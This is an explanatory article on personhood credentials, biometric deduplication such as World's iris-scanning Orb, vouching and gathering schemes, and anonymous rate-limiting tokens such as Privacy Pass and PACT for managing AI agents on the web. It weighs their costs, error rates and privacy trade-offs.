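Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, already vouch for one another by signing cryptographic keys. Each newcomer needs signatures from two existing developers, but the system works only if everyone can see who signed for whom. *Zero Knowledge Proofs for the Decentralized Trust Graph*, by Garg and Montgomery, describes an alternative in which people prove that others have endorsed them without revealing who did.

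With vouching alone, false members can vouch for more false members, as Douceur identified. Using the two types of credential together addresses this weakness. OpenVTC's *Personhood Credential (PHC)* explains that a proof can show that both people in a relationship hold credentials from the same community. If that community issues only one credential per person, a thousand invented developers can't vouch for each other.

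*Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, by the Linux Foundation's LF Decentralized Trust project, traces the Foundation's interest to the XZ attack, in which a fictitious developer spent two years gaining control of a popular Linux utility. A personhood credential might not have stopped that attack, because whoever was behind the fictitious developer could have enrolled as a real person. They would have found it harder to get relationship credentials from developers who had met them. In October, Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) proposed in *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* that the kernel project adopt such a system.

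### Can AI pass offline or break the cryptography?

Adler and colleagues argue that a credential can prove personhood because AI can neither pass convincingly as a person offline nor bypass state-of-the-art cryptography.

Software still can't hand over a passport in an office, but this protects only issuers who check people offline. Adler and colleagues also let an issuer rely on an earlier offline step, such as getting a passport. If the issuer then asks only for a photo of the passport and a video call, software may be able to fake both. DiResta reports that AI models can generate photorealistic identity documents. An employee of the engineering company Arup wired about $25.5 million to criminals after a video meeting with deepfakes of colleagues. Reading a passport's chip is safer because the state has signed the data on it, though the chip doesn't show who is holding the passport.

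DiResta describes agents that recruit people for offline tasks through a service called RentAHuman. Instead of passing as a person, an agent could have a recruit enrol in person and hand over the credential. But each recruit can get only one credential from that issuer, so an operator who wants 1,000 accounts needs 1,000 people. The number of accounts an operator can get therefore depends more on how cheaply people will sell or rent their credentials than on what AI can do offline.

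The premise about cryptography has weakened more. In 2024, Adler and colleagues wrote that neither people nor AI had known efficient methods for solving certain problems that underlie cryptography. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a new attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. The model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, it cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the larger versions remain impractical to attack. In a benchmark described in Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), five models each broke between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes that had no known practical break.

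On November 30, Anthropic published four more papers. Three support the security of standards meant to withstand quantum computers, and one describes a new attack on two such standards. The attack would need a quantum computer and more operations than there are atoms in the universe, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic have also found unpublished weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where*, reports that the companies confirmed this on December 5 without naming the algorithms. They said that the new post-quantum standards were unaffected and that the public faced no immediate threat. Both now plan to finish switching their own systems to post-quantum algorithms by mid-2027, years ahead of their previous schedules.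 Until they name the algorithms, outsiders can't tell whether a credential design uses one of them.

In a credential, the hash H(*s*, A) is probably safer than the issuer's signature. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) argues that ciphers such as AES look robust because they scramble data in ways that are hard to untangle. Common hash functions are built more like these ciphers. The signature uses public-key cryptography, which relies on a handful of mathematical problems, and too few people have studied them to rule out better attacks.

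Anyone who could forge that signature could create credentials for as many fake people as they liked. The issuer could recover by changing its algorithm and issuing new credentials. If the part that hides *s* failed instead, anyone with the services' old records might be able to link them, and upgrading the system later would not undo that.

Mistakes in the code are a more immediate risk. The cryptocurrency Zcash uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a payment is valid without revealing the amount or the parties. *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that the security researcher Taylor Hornby used Claude Opus 4.8 in May to find a check that wasn't enforcing its rule. *Security researcher finds Zcash vulnerability allowing 'unlimited' counterfeit minting; ZEC drops 31%* (The Block) adds that the flaw was four years old and produced unlimited,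 undetectable counterfeit coins in a test. The developers fixed it within days.

A personhood system with a similar flaw would accept proofs for people who don't exist. Because a valid proof reveals nothing about its holder, services couldn't tell which of their accounts were fake.

### One person, several credentials

With a single issuer, each person would have at most one credential, but everyone would depend on an organisation that could turn them away. Adler and colleagues therefore favour several issuers. Someone who distrusts the government could enrol with a non-profit, and someone who lost one credential could get another elsewhere. However, one person could then hold a credential from each issuer.

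Ana's second credential would contain a different secret, so the forum would see a new pseudonym and treat her as a new person. If the forum accepts credentials from three issuers, she can open three accounts, and the forum cannot detect this because the credentials hide her identity.

A limit of three accounts per person controls spam almost as well as a limit of one, but the difference matters in a vote. Suppose 1,000 people take part in a consultation, 900 with one credential and 100 with four. Those 100 are 10% of the people but control 400 of the 1,300 accounts, or 31%. People who bother to collect extra credentials may also have the strongest views, which would bias the result.

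A service can guarantee "one person, one account" only if it accepts a single issuer, or several issuers, no two of which can enrol the same person. Adler and colleagues suggest combining issuers that serve separate populations, such as two states that each require residence. But official records may not prevent overlap between states. Porcelli notes that EU rules require a person's identity data to be unique within each member state, but don't rule out the same person having a second set in another.

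Adler and colleagues also suggest that issuers relying on the same identity card could check with each other before granting a credential, which would restore the limit among those issuers. But the issuers would have to share some information about who has enrolled, and some people will have chosen one issuer to avoid another.

The secret has to be random to protect the holder. If it were the card number, every issuer's credential would produce the same pseudonym for that person, but a computer could try all billion possible nine-digit numbers to find whose number produced a given pseudonym. Random secrets from different issuers don't match, so their credentials produce different pseudonyms for the same person.

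### What a valid credential leaves open

Even with a single careful issuer and flawless cryptography, a valid proof shows only that someone's credential is linked to an account. As Porcelli says, it doesn't show that the credential's holder is the one reading, and a machine may have written a page that a person vouches for.

Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who uses an AI agent to deceive people through a verified dating profile. The credential limits that person to one profile but doesn't prevent the deception. A dating site that wanted to ban agents would still have to look for signs of automation, such as an account active at all hours, even though credentials were supposed to reduce the need for this kind of detection.

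Adler and colleagues want people to be able to authorise agents, so they do not treat all use of agents as a failure. That suits a complaint office that only needs to know that a real person is behind each complaint, but it doesn't help an employer whose staff must understand the rules on bribery. The employer already knows whose account is taking the course and has no reason to fear that anyone has enrolled twice. An employee could present a valid credential and then have an agent answer the quiz, without learning the rules.

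## How issuers check that an applicant is a new human being

Before the issuer signed Ana's credential, it had to establish that she was human and that it had never given her one before. A clerk can see at a glance that she is human, but to check that she is new, the issuer has to rule out that she is anyone it has already enrolled. That work grows with each person who joins, and no clerk can remember 18 million faces.

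An issuer can prevent one person from collecting several credentials by counting everyone at the same moment, so that nobody has time to get a second one. It can also ask people who know the applicant, or rely on a government that has already registered its citizens. Or it can measure a part of the body that differs from person to person and search its records for a match.

### Counting everyone at the same moment

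The gatherings that Borge and colleagues described in 2017 build on "pseudonym parties", which Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed in *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms* (2008). The organisers close the entrance to a hall at a set time, then let people out one by one, giving each a token. Anyone who wanted a second token would have to get back in after the entrance had closed.

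People at a pseudonym party don't have to show a document, and the organisers keep no biometric records. Without those records, the organisers can't tell next year's newcomers from people who already have a token, so the old tokens have to expire and everyone has to come back. If a party takes two hours including travel, and people value their time at $10 an hour, a yearly token costs each of them $20, not counting the hall. People who are in hospital or at work that day don't get a token.

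A whole country needs many halls, and the organisers all have to close the doors at the same time. They also have to trust each other's counts, since a dishonest team could keep some tokens for itself.

The Encointer project runs small local currencies, including one in Zurich, and has the participants check each other. Its software randomly assigns them to small groups, which meet at local solar noon and use their phones to confirm who came. At the equator, noon moves west at about 1,670 kilometres an hour, faster than an airliner, so nobody can attend one meeting and fly to the next. Noon moves more slowly nearer the poles, so meeting places there need more careful spacing.

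Assigning people to groups at random makes it hard for friends to vouch for somebody who isn't there. Suppose three members of a group of five can certify an absent person. If 10% of all participants are taking part in the fraud, fewer than 1% of groups will have a dishonest majority, but if 40% are, nearly a third of groups will. Encointer's communities have been small, so its experience is weak evidence of how the method would work for millions of people.

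Idena, which started in 2019, moved the gathering online. Its members all over the world take a short test at the same time. Each puzzle shows four pictures in two different orders, and the member picks the order that tells a sensible story. Members make the puzzles, and newcomers need an invitation to join. The main part of the test lasts about two minutes, which leaves one person little time to take it for two accounts. At its height, Idena had roughly ten thousand accounts, though some people controlled more than one.

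This kind of time limit restricts people but not software. In a hall, each token requires a person to be present, but an agent that can solve Idena's puzzles could take a thousand tests in the same two minutes. Like any CAPTCHA, the scheme therefore depends on puzzles that software can't solve. Putting pictures in order is no longer a safe choice, because the best model in Song and colleagues' benchmark ordered photographs correctly almost every time.

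### Asking people who know the applicant

BrightID uses software to analyse a network of links between accounts, and requires no documents or scans. Users link their accounts to those of people they know or meet on a video call. One person can create 1,000 accounts and link them to each other in an afternoon, but needs a real person's cooperation for every link to the rest of the network. A common method starts with accounts that the operators already trust and passes trust along the links for a few steps. If only five links lead to a cluster of 1,000 accounts, little trust reaches it, and the software can reject the whole cluster.

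The method works much less well against a single extra account. Someone could link one account to colleagues and another to relatives. All the links would be genuine, and the accounts would look like two ordinary people with different friends. A newcomer who knows nobody on BrightID also looks much like a fake. The method is therefore better suited to keeping large groups of false accounts out of a service than to holding a vote. BrightID has verified tens of thousands of people.

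Proof of Humanity, which launched on the Ethereum blockchain in 2021, adds public scrutiny. An applicant uploads a photograph and a short video, pays a deposit and finds a member to vouch for them. Anyone can then challenge the application over the next few days, for example by pointing to an earlier entry with the same face. An online jury settles the dispute, and a successful challenger wins the deposit, which gives strangers a reason to look for duplicates.

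People who check the register for duplicates have many faces to compare. It has grown to just over 10,000 people, which makes about 50 million pairs. The videos are also public, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to use a pseudonym. And a search for duplicates can't expose a generated video of a person who doesn't exist, because the face won't match anyone in the register. The scheme then depends on the member who vouched for the applicant, and who risks being removed from the register for supporting a false entry.

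### Relying on a government

A phone can read the chip in a modern passport and check the state's digital signature on the owner's name, date of birth and photograph. States have issued more than a billion of these passports, so this route starts with far more potential users than the others. It is also cheap for anyone who already has a passport.

A passport shows that a state has registered someone, but it is weaker evidence that the person has not enrolled before. If the issuer identifies people by passport number, it will mistake someone with a renewed passport, or a dual national using a second one, for a new applicant. If it uses name, date of birth and nationality instead, it will treat two people who share all three as one person, and someone who changes their name on marrying as a new person. The issuer also has to trust every state whose passports it accepts, since a government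 can issue valid passports to people who don't exist.

The EU Digital Identity Wallet would move this check to national registers. Each member state checks a resident's identity and puts signed data on their phone for them to show to services. A 2024 law gives the states until the end of 2026 to offer a wallet, so in early December they had a few weeks left. Banks and some other private services have about another year before they must accept it. The version with pseudonyms that Porcelli considers ideal is not ready, so the wallet can prove identity or an attribute such as age but is not yet a personhood credential.

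India's Aadhaar programme went further than checking documents. It gives residents a number that they use for welfare and other services, so people had an incentive to enrol twice and collect two subsidies. Daugman explains in *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity* that the programme therefore had to compare every new applicant's biometrics with those of everyone on file before issuing a number. It has enrolled 1.4 billion people this way, which shows that an issuer can search for duplicates at that scale. However, Aadhaar is a state identity system that ties each number to a name.

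### World and the Orb

World, formerly Worldcoin, is designed to do the same search without learning anyone's name. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the project, and the company Tools for Humanity develops it. Applicants go in person to an Orb, a metal sphere roughly the size of a football.

1. The Orb photographs the applicant's face and irises. Infrared sensors help it tell a live person from a printed picture or a screen, which reflect infrared light differently from skin and eyes.
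2. Software turns the pattern of each iris into an iris code, which is a long string of 0s and 1s.
3. The system compares the new code with all earlier codes. Two photographs of one eye never produce quite the same code, because the light and the eyelids differ, so the system measures what share of the bits disagree. For two different eyes, that share is close to half. If it falls below a set threshold, the system treats the two codes as coming from the same eye and refuses the applicant.
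4. If the system finds no match, the applicant gets a World ID, which they can use with zero-knowledge proofs like Ana's. The Orb's signed pictures go to the applicant's phone.

Deepfakes are harder to use against an Orb than against a phone. An applicant controls their own phone and may be able to feed it a false video, but the Orb has its own cameras, and its operator can see who is there. But everyone who relies on a World ID has to trust the Orb's makers and operators, because a compromised Orb could enrol people who don't exist.

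To make the comparison, World must keep data from every applicant. It first kept the iris codes in its own system. In May 2024 the company announced that it had moved them to a system that splits each code among several parties and had deleted the old codes, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin open sources multi party computation system*.

To split the number 1 among three parties, a computer picks two random digits, say 5 and 9, and then chooses a third, 7, so that the total, 21, ends in 1. Each party gets one digit and can't work out the hidden number from it. Suppose the computer also splits the number 3, into 2, 4 and 7. The parties can add the two hidden numbers without seeing either. Each party adds its own two digits and keeps the last digit of the result, which gives 7, 3 and 4. These add up to 14, which ends in 4, the sum of 1 and 3.

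Comparing iris codes also takes multiplication, which requires the parties to exchange more random-looking numbers. That makes each comparison slower and more expensive, and every applicant has to be compared with each person on file. In the toy version, all three parties would have to pool their digits to recover a number, but in some practical schemes any two of them are enough.

The protection depends on who the parties are. World began with two parties and later moved to three, according to Least Authority's 2024 security audit, *World*. By June 2025 the operators were the blockchain company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korean institute KAIST and a research centre at UC Berkeley, according to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*. Neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation ran any of the computers.

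World's technology creates a database that no single operator can read, though *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) reports that there is no central database of individuals. Applicants have to trust the operators not to combine their shares of the data, and they can't replace an iris as they would a stolen password. Regulators in several countries have ordered World to stop scanning or to delete data.

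Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that, by World's own count, about 17.9 million people had verified at an Orb by April 2026. The company had planned on a billion. InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Business Insider's coverage, suggests that people may be reluctant to hand over biometric data and that the trip to an Orb puts them off. World launched in 2023, and at its average pace since then, it would need about 150 years to reach a billion.

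Partly for that reason, World now also offers proofs that don't require an Orb. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* describes two of them. "Proof of Presence" uses a quick check by phone, and "Proof of Attributes" uses government credentials to confirm an age or nationality without revealing who the holder is. Only people who have been to an Orb can get "Proof of Human", which shows that the holder is unique. A service that wants to limit each person to one account therefore needs to know which of the three proofs a visitor has shown.

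World has also looked for users through other companies. In April 2026, World announced that Docusign, Okta, Tinder, Vercel and Zoom were bringing its proof of human to their customers. On Tinder, users who have been to an Orb can get a mark on their profile.

The Zoom product became generally available to business customers in October. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, describes how the product compares the Orb's picture of a person's face with a new selfie and with frames from the video call. If all three match, a badge appears on that person's video for everyone to see. One check keeps the badge active for 24 hours by default, but an employer can extend this to 30 days, so the check behind a badge can be up to a month old.

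A badge on a video call also has a different purpose from the iris search, which was built to detect people enrolling twice. A finance worker who gets a call from the boss wants to know that the caller is the boss, and for that the Orb serves mainly as a trustworthy camera.

Bain Capital and VanEck plan to keep Orbs in their offices so that staff can enrol without travelling. World presented the Zoom check as part of a set of products for banks, but Torpey notes that nobody has named a bank as a customer. Some of the first financial firms to sign up have a stake in World's success, because Pantera Capital and the cryptocurrency arm of Bain Capital have both bought its digital currency. Their interest is therefore weak evidence that other firms will want the product.

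### Why uniqueness is hard at scale

A search for duplicates can wrongly refuse an honest applicant whose code resembles somebody else's. Suppose each comparison between two different people produces a false match with probability *f*. If *N* people are on file and the comparisons are independent, the chance of no false match is (1 − *f*)^*N*, so the system wrongly refuses a new applicant with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

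If a system wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons, an honest applicant checked against 18 million people on file would match 18 of them on average, and would have about one chance in 66 million of getting through. If the error rate is one in ten billion, the chance of a wrongful refusal falls to about 0.18%.

Earlier applicants joined when the database was smaller, so their average risk was about half as high, or 0.09%. Over 18 million enrolments, the system would still turn away about 16,000 people as duplicates of a stranger. They might find it hard to appeal, because the evidence against them is a match between two codes that nobody can look at.

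Daugman, a Cambridge computer scientist whose methods underlie much of iris recognition, compares false matches in a database to shared birthdays in a group. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, because 23 people make 253 pairs. A database of *N* people likewise contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, each of which could be a false match. If *f* is the chance that two different people falsely match, at least one false match becomes more likely than not once *N* reaches about √(1.386/*f*).

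Daugman takes one false match in 1,000 comparisons as a good standard for face recognition. At that rate, comparing everyone in a group of 38 people with everyone else is more likely than not to produce a false match. A phone can safely use a face to check that its owner is holding it, because it compares the face with only one other. An issuer that searched millions of faces for duplicates would find false matches for almost every applicant. Face recognition algorithms also can't tell identical twins apart, and about 1% of people have an identical twin. Identical twins' irises differ as much as those of strangers.

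Irises do better because their patterns are far more random. Daugman's iris code has 2,048 bits, but neighbouring bits tend to agree, so it contains only about as much randomness as 245 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of getting fewer than 30% heads in 245 tosses is still less than one in a billion, and two codes from different eyes are about as unlikely to disagree on fewer than 30% of their bits.

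Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested Daugman's predictions with up to 1.2 trillion comparisons. Earlier collections of iris pictures had contained false duplicates, in some cases because student volunteers changed their names to get paid twice. NIST avoided this by comparing two groups who lived far apart and could not overlap. The table applies the error rates they measured to World's current size and to its goal of a billion people.

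| Share of bits that may disagree | Measured rate of false matches | Honest applicants refused, 18 million on file | Honest applicants refused, 1 billion on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1 in 3.4 million | 99.5% | nearly 100% |
| 32% | 1 in 24 million | 53% | nearly 100% |
| 31% | 1 in 165 million | 10% | 99.8% |
| 30% | 1 in 2 billion | 0.9% | 39% |
| 28% | 1 in 40 billion | 0.05% | 2.5% |

A small change in the threshold determines whether the system works. Most of the measurements were close to Daugman's predictions, but false matches at the strictest threshold were more than twice as common as predicted. All these rates are for one eye and Daugman's kind of code. World uses its own cameras and software, so its rates may be better or worse.

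Checking both eyes makes false matches much rarer. At a threshold of 29%, Daugman puts the chance of a false match at about 10⁻¹⁰ for one eye. A person's two irises are almost independent, so the chance that both match a stranger's is about 10⁻²⁰. The database would have to reach about 12 billion people, more than are alive, before even one false match became likely. With a single eye at the same threshold, World would get too many false matches even at its current size.

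An issuer that refuses an applicant only if both eyes match an earlier record is more likely to miss repeat applicants, because a poor picture of either eye makes them look new. If it refuses an applicant when either eye matches, it catches more repeat applicants but wrongly refuses about twice as many honest people as it would using one eye.

A 2013 NIST evaluation measured how often iris searches miss somebody who is on file. In a database of 1.6 million people, some systems missed the person in fewer than 1.5% of searches using one eye, and using both eyes halved that. At a miss rate of 0.75%, about 135,000 of the 18 million World ID holders would get a second ID if they all tried once. Most would never try, and the technology has probably improved since 2013. However, these misses were not deliberate, and somebody who is trying to avoid a match may be missed more often.

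Daugman finds that a stricter threshold for matching irises can make false matches 10,000 to 100,000 times rarer while less than doubling the misses. An issuer can therefore protect honest applicants without letting in many more cheats, which is the best argument for using irises over other parts of the body.

False matches are more likely in some ethnic groups than in others because their iris patterns are less random, with a range equivalent to about 225 to 265 coin tosses. With one eye and a threshold of 28%, a false match becomes likely among 134,000 people at the bottom of that range and among 1.02 million at the top. By Daugman's formula, each comparison is about 58 times as likely to produce a false match at the bottom as at the top. Daugman's West African sample was close to the bottom, at 228. With both eyes and a strict threshold, even the higher rate is tiny, but an issuer that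 used only one eye or a looser threshold would wrongly refuse far more people from some groups than from others.

### How the routes compare

The entries in this table are judgements based on the designs and evidence above. Resistance to a second enrolment is how well a method stops one person from enrolling twice with their own body or name. It does not cover people who sell or lend a credential.

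| Route | Cost per person | Resistance to a second enrolment | Resistance to deepfakes | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatherings in person | A few hours, every time the token expires | High if all sites close their doors at once | High | The organisers at every site, or most members of each group |
| Vouching | Some time and willing acquaintances, plus a deposit for Proof of Humanity | Low for one extra account, higher for large clusters | Low to moderate, since people often meet by video | Other members, and whoever runs the analysis or the jury |
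| Simultaneous online tests | A few minutes, every few weeks | Moderate against people, low against software | Low, since nobody sees the applicant | The makers of the puzzles, and the assumption that software can't solve them |
| Government documents | Low for people who have one | Moderate for passports, high within one well-kept national register | High for the signed data, lower if a selfie is the only link to the holder | Every state whose documents count |
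| Iris scan at an Orb | One trip for the applicant, plus machines and staff for the issuer | High, if the threshold is strict and few matches go missing | High while the Orbs are secure | The Orb's makers and operators, and the parties that hold the split codes |

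## The case for limiting use whether the user is human or not

A website that sells concert tickets needs customers who pay and servers that can cope when sales open. If Ana's agent books one seat while she sleeps, the site makes the same sale as if she had stayed up to book it herself. But a human tout who buys 300 seats by hand does real harm.

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (April 2026) argues that websites need to know how a visitor behaves, rather than whether the visitor is human. Sites want some bots, such as search crawlers, and would like to keep out some people. An assistant that books a ticket does what its owner would have done by hand. On this view, a site needs to know, for example, whether a request is part of an attack or whether a crawler sends back enough readers to justify the load it creates, and learning that the visitor is human doesn't answer either question.

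Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said in June that bots made up around 56% of internet traffic (TechSpot, 2026). He had not expected them to overtake people until near the end of 2027. The figure doesn't show how many of those bots were acting for a particular person.

The argument works better for a shop than for a newspaper funded by advertising. Advertisers pay for human readers, and an agent that fetches and summarises an article never displays the ads. Cloudflare concedes that publishers can't tell whether a copied page will serve one reader or help train a model used by a million. Limiting requests would reduce what these visits cost the newspaper, but it wouldn't restore the lost advertising revenue. Cloudflare expects many such sites to put everything behind a login if no better option emerges.

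### Decentralised, anonymous, accountable

A rate limit is a cap on how much one user may do in a given time. To apply one, a site must know which requests come from the same user, and most sites guess from the internet address. A site might allow ten requests a second from an ordinary address and a hundred from one that many people appear to share. AI agents make this guess less reliable. Thousands of people's agents may run in the same data centre on identical software, so a site that blocks the address of one abusive agent also blocks the other agents that use it.

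Cloudflare describes the underlying difficulty as a trilemma, arguing that a system for controlling access can have any two of three properties but not all three. The properties are anonymity, decentralisation (no central body decides who takes part) and accountability (people who misbehave can't escape the consequences by opening a new account).

| Combination | Example | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
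| Decentralised and anonymous | The open web | A blocked visitor can return under a new account |
| Decentralised and accountable | "Log in with" buttons | The visitor has to register, and another company learns which sites they use |
| Anonymous and accountable | No widely used system for visitors | Somebody has to set rules and enforce them on everyone |

The nearest precedent for the last row is the certificate system that websites use to prove a connection is genuine. Its rules make server operators accountable, but nothing similar exists for visitors. A personhood credential from a single issuer would also belong in that row.

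The trilemma is an observation about existing systems, and Cloudflare doesn't prove that it must hold. The company insists that the open web has to stay decentralised, but admits it doesn't yet fully know how to add the other two properties. Each tool it favours tries to add a little more accountability without giving up anonymity.

### Tokens that run out

Privacy Pass, the standard behind the anonymous tokens that let visitors skip CAPTCHAs, can also enforce a rate limit. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes how this might work for AI agents. Suppose Ana logs in to the company that runs her agent and can then get, say, 100 tokens an hour. To make each token, her software picks a random number. An issuer signs it with a blind signature like Chaum's, so nobody can later connect the token to Ana.

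Each request to a website uses up one token. The site checks the token's signature and looks for its number in a list of used tokens. If the number is new, the site adds it to the list and answers the request. The AI company has a reason to limit how many tokens its users have, since an issuer could stop trusting a company that let them have too many.

The scheme has a serious gap because nobody can cancel a single user's tokens. If Ana's agent starts guessing passwords on its third request, the site can refuse that request, but it can't tell which later tokens are hers, so she can still use the other 97. Cancelling everybody's tokens would stop her, but all the honest users would lose theirs too.

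Issuing tokens in bulk is also inefficient, since each takes about half a kilobyte of data, or 500 kilobytes for a thousand requests. Ana can't safely show the same token to two sites, because they could compare records and match the number.

Anonymous Credit Tokens replace the pile of tokens with one credential that contains a counter. Suppose Ana's starts at 100.

1. Her browser presents the credential with a zero-knowledge proof that the issuer signed it and that the counter is high enough for this request. The site doesn't learn whether it stands at 100 or 12.
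2. The site decides how to change the counter. It might subtract 1 for an ordinary page, subtract 50 for something suspicious, or add 20 after a purchase.
3. The site returns a new credential with the changed counter and a fresh random number, so that it can't recognise Ana next time.

The counter has to stay hidden because a site could otherwise use it to track users. If a site set only Ana's counter to 8,317, it would recognize her when she came back.

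Only one copy of the credential is valid at a time, so Ana's browser has to wait for the new one before making another request. If her agent attacks, the site can now keep the credential and return nothing. A related design, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials, allows many requests at once but doesn't let the site respond to behavior this way.

As with a personhood credential, a site may still recognise Ana in other ways. In the basic design, checking a credential also requires the issuer's private key, so only sites behind Cloudflare could accept one that Cloudflare issued. Versions that anyone can check are possible but require more computation.

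Engineers are still writing the standard. Schlesinger of Google and Meunier of Cloudflare published a draft, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens*, in March 2026. Schlesinger reports in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* that both companies are exploring the tokens as a way to limit AI agents.

### How PACT would work

A counter restrains Ana only if she can't get a new credential whenever the old one runs low. Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which Cloudflare and several browser makers announced in June 2026, are meant to solve this problem. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, starts from the idea that a rate limit has to be tied to something an attacker can't easily get more of, such as a phone number, a paid subscription, or an account that has been in good standing for years.

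An Anchor is an organisation that can vouch for something scarce, and it hands out anonymous tokens called Endorsements. A Moderator manages rate limits for one or more websites. It decides which Anchors to trust and grants a Credential, which works like an Anonymous Credit Token, in exchange for an Endorsement. A website would often be its own Moderator.

Mozilla's main example is a VPN, a service that hides its customers' internet addresses by sending their traffic through its own computers. Many sites block VPNs because they can't tell abusive customers from the rest. Suppose Ana subscribes to a VPN and wants to read a newspaper online.

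1. When Ana visits her VPN provider's website, the provider acts as an Anchor and gives her browser a batch of Endorsements.
2. When she first opens the newspaper, her browser spends one of them with the newspaper's Moderator. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the Endorsement came from one of the Anchors the Moderator trusts, but not which one. The Moderator gives her a Credential with a starting balance.
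3. As she reads, her browser presents the Credential, and the Moderator raises or lowers the balance. If she tries to copy the whole archive, it can refuse to return the Credential.

All of this would happen in the background. A visitor without a suitable Endorsement would have to pass a CAPTCHA or log in, as they do now.

An agent that Ana sends to the newspaper can use her Credential, and she bears the consequences if it misbehaves. The company that runs the agent could instead become an Anchor and vouch for its agents. Either way, the newspaper doesn't need agent-detection software, which is unreliable.

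Limiting use protects against abuse because anyone who reaches the limit has to pay to start again. If each Credential allows 100 requests, someone who wants to make a million needs 10,000 Credentials. If each Credential requires a separate $5 subscription, they cost $50,000, or 5 cents a request. Hardly any spam earns that much. But the cost depends on how many Endorsements come with a subscription. If one subscription yielded ten Credentials, the million requests would cost $5,000.

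Tickets are harder to protect this way. If a site sells one seat per Credential, the tout pays $1,500 for enough subscriptions to buy 300 seats. At a profit of $50 a seat, those seats bring in $15,000. Like a CAPTCHA, a rate limit deters people who need many requests and gain little from each.

### Why the weakest Anchor sets the starting balance

Everyone has to start with the same balance because PACT hides the Anchor from the Moderator. The Moderator would prefer to give a larger balance to someone with a paid subscription than to someone with a free email account, but it can't distinguish between them. PACT hides the Anchor because knowing that Ana came through a particular VPN provider would reveal something about her, and knowing all her Anchors might identify her.

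Suppose the Moderator trusts both the VPN provider and an email service where a new account costs an attacker 10 cents. The attacker will use the email service, and at 100 requests per Credential, a million requests now cost $1,000. To bring the price back up to $50,000, the Moderator has to cut the starting balance to two requests for everyone, including Ana, who has paid for a subscription.

Mozilla answers that the balance can grow with good behaviour. That may work well for regular readers, but it helps less on a first visit, when sites most often lose people. The Moderator could also drop the email service, but that would shut out visitors who have no other Anchor.

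To choose sensibly, the Moderator needs to know which Anchors abusive visitors come from. Mozilla proposes a calculation on split data, similar in principle to the one World uses for iris codes. Each visitor would supply an encrypted record of their Anchor, and the system would reveal only totals. The Moderator might learn that half the abuse came through one email service without finding out which visitors used it.

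### Personhood or scarcity

The partners have described PACT's foundation in two ways. According to TechSpot, Cloudflare said that sites with "strong knowledge of personhood" would issue the tokens, which would show that a person is involved or that an agent is acting for one. In Mozilla's design, an Anchor vouches only for something scarce. The two descriptions overlap slightly, since Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* also refers at one point to trusting that a visitor is "a real person within its limits".

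The difference matters because scarcity doesn't limit anyone to one Credential. Ana might have a VPN subscription, a phone number and an old email account, and each could get her a separate Credential. This is a problem mainly where people are counted, as it is with personhood credentials from several issuers. If a city council held a consultation with one vote per Credential, a company could get a thousand votes by spending $5,000 on subscriptions.

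The stricter the personhood requirement, the fewer organisations can vouch for people, and the stronger the charge that PACT would create new gatekeepers. For example, a VPN provider that accepts anonymous payment knows that somebody has paid, but not that the customer is a distinct human being. It could be an Anchor under Mozilla's account, but perhaps not under Cloudflare's. TechSpot notes that nobody has yet said what "strong knowledge of personhood" means in practice.

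PACT is still a proposal, so nobody has measured how much abuse it would stop. Manic (2026) reported in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* at the end of July that websites couldn't use it yet. The partners, who also include Google, Microsoft and Shopify, plan to submit it to standards bodies. Mozilla says many details are unsettled and the whole system still needs a rigorous privacy and security analysis.

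### Approved devices

Device attestation is already in use and needs no new network of Anchors. It is a signed statement from a device's hardware about the software the device is running. Since 2022, Apple devices have been able to get Private Access Tokens, which are Privacy Pass tokens based on such a statement. A device gets a limited number of tokens at a time, and a website that receives a token can't link it to the owner's other visits. Mozilla credits Apple for the tokens' privacy and for showing that rate limits are useful to websites.

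It objects that the scarce resource is an expensive device whose manufacturer decides what software may run on it. Apple's system also relies on the party that vouches for the device and the party that issues the tokens not to pool their records. It is reasonable to expect this of two companies with a contract, but not of an open system where any site might take either role.

Google's Web Environment Integrity proposal went further. It would have told websites which browser, operating system and device a visitor was using, so that sites could reject any they didn't approve of. The developer of a new browser would have had to persuade every such site to accept it. Google abandoned the proposal in 2023.

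Mozilla makes a browser but doesn't control a major phone system, so it would lose out if websites trusted only approved devices. Cloudflare has supported Apple's kind of token, but it sets a similar limit. It wants anyone, anywhere, to be able to build their own device and browser and still reach the web, and says that work on these tools should stop if attestation by particular manufacturers becomes the only workable signal. Cloudflare admits that the technology carries this danger, because a system that lets websites require proof that a visitor solved a challenge can also let them require proof that the visitor owns a recent phone.

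### Agents that declare themselves

A site may want to treat agents differently from people even if both stay within its usage limits. It might offer agents a simpler page, or bar them from a competition. Either requires agents to identify themselves in a way that others can't fake.

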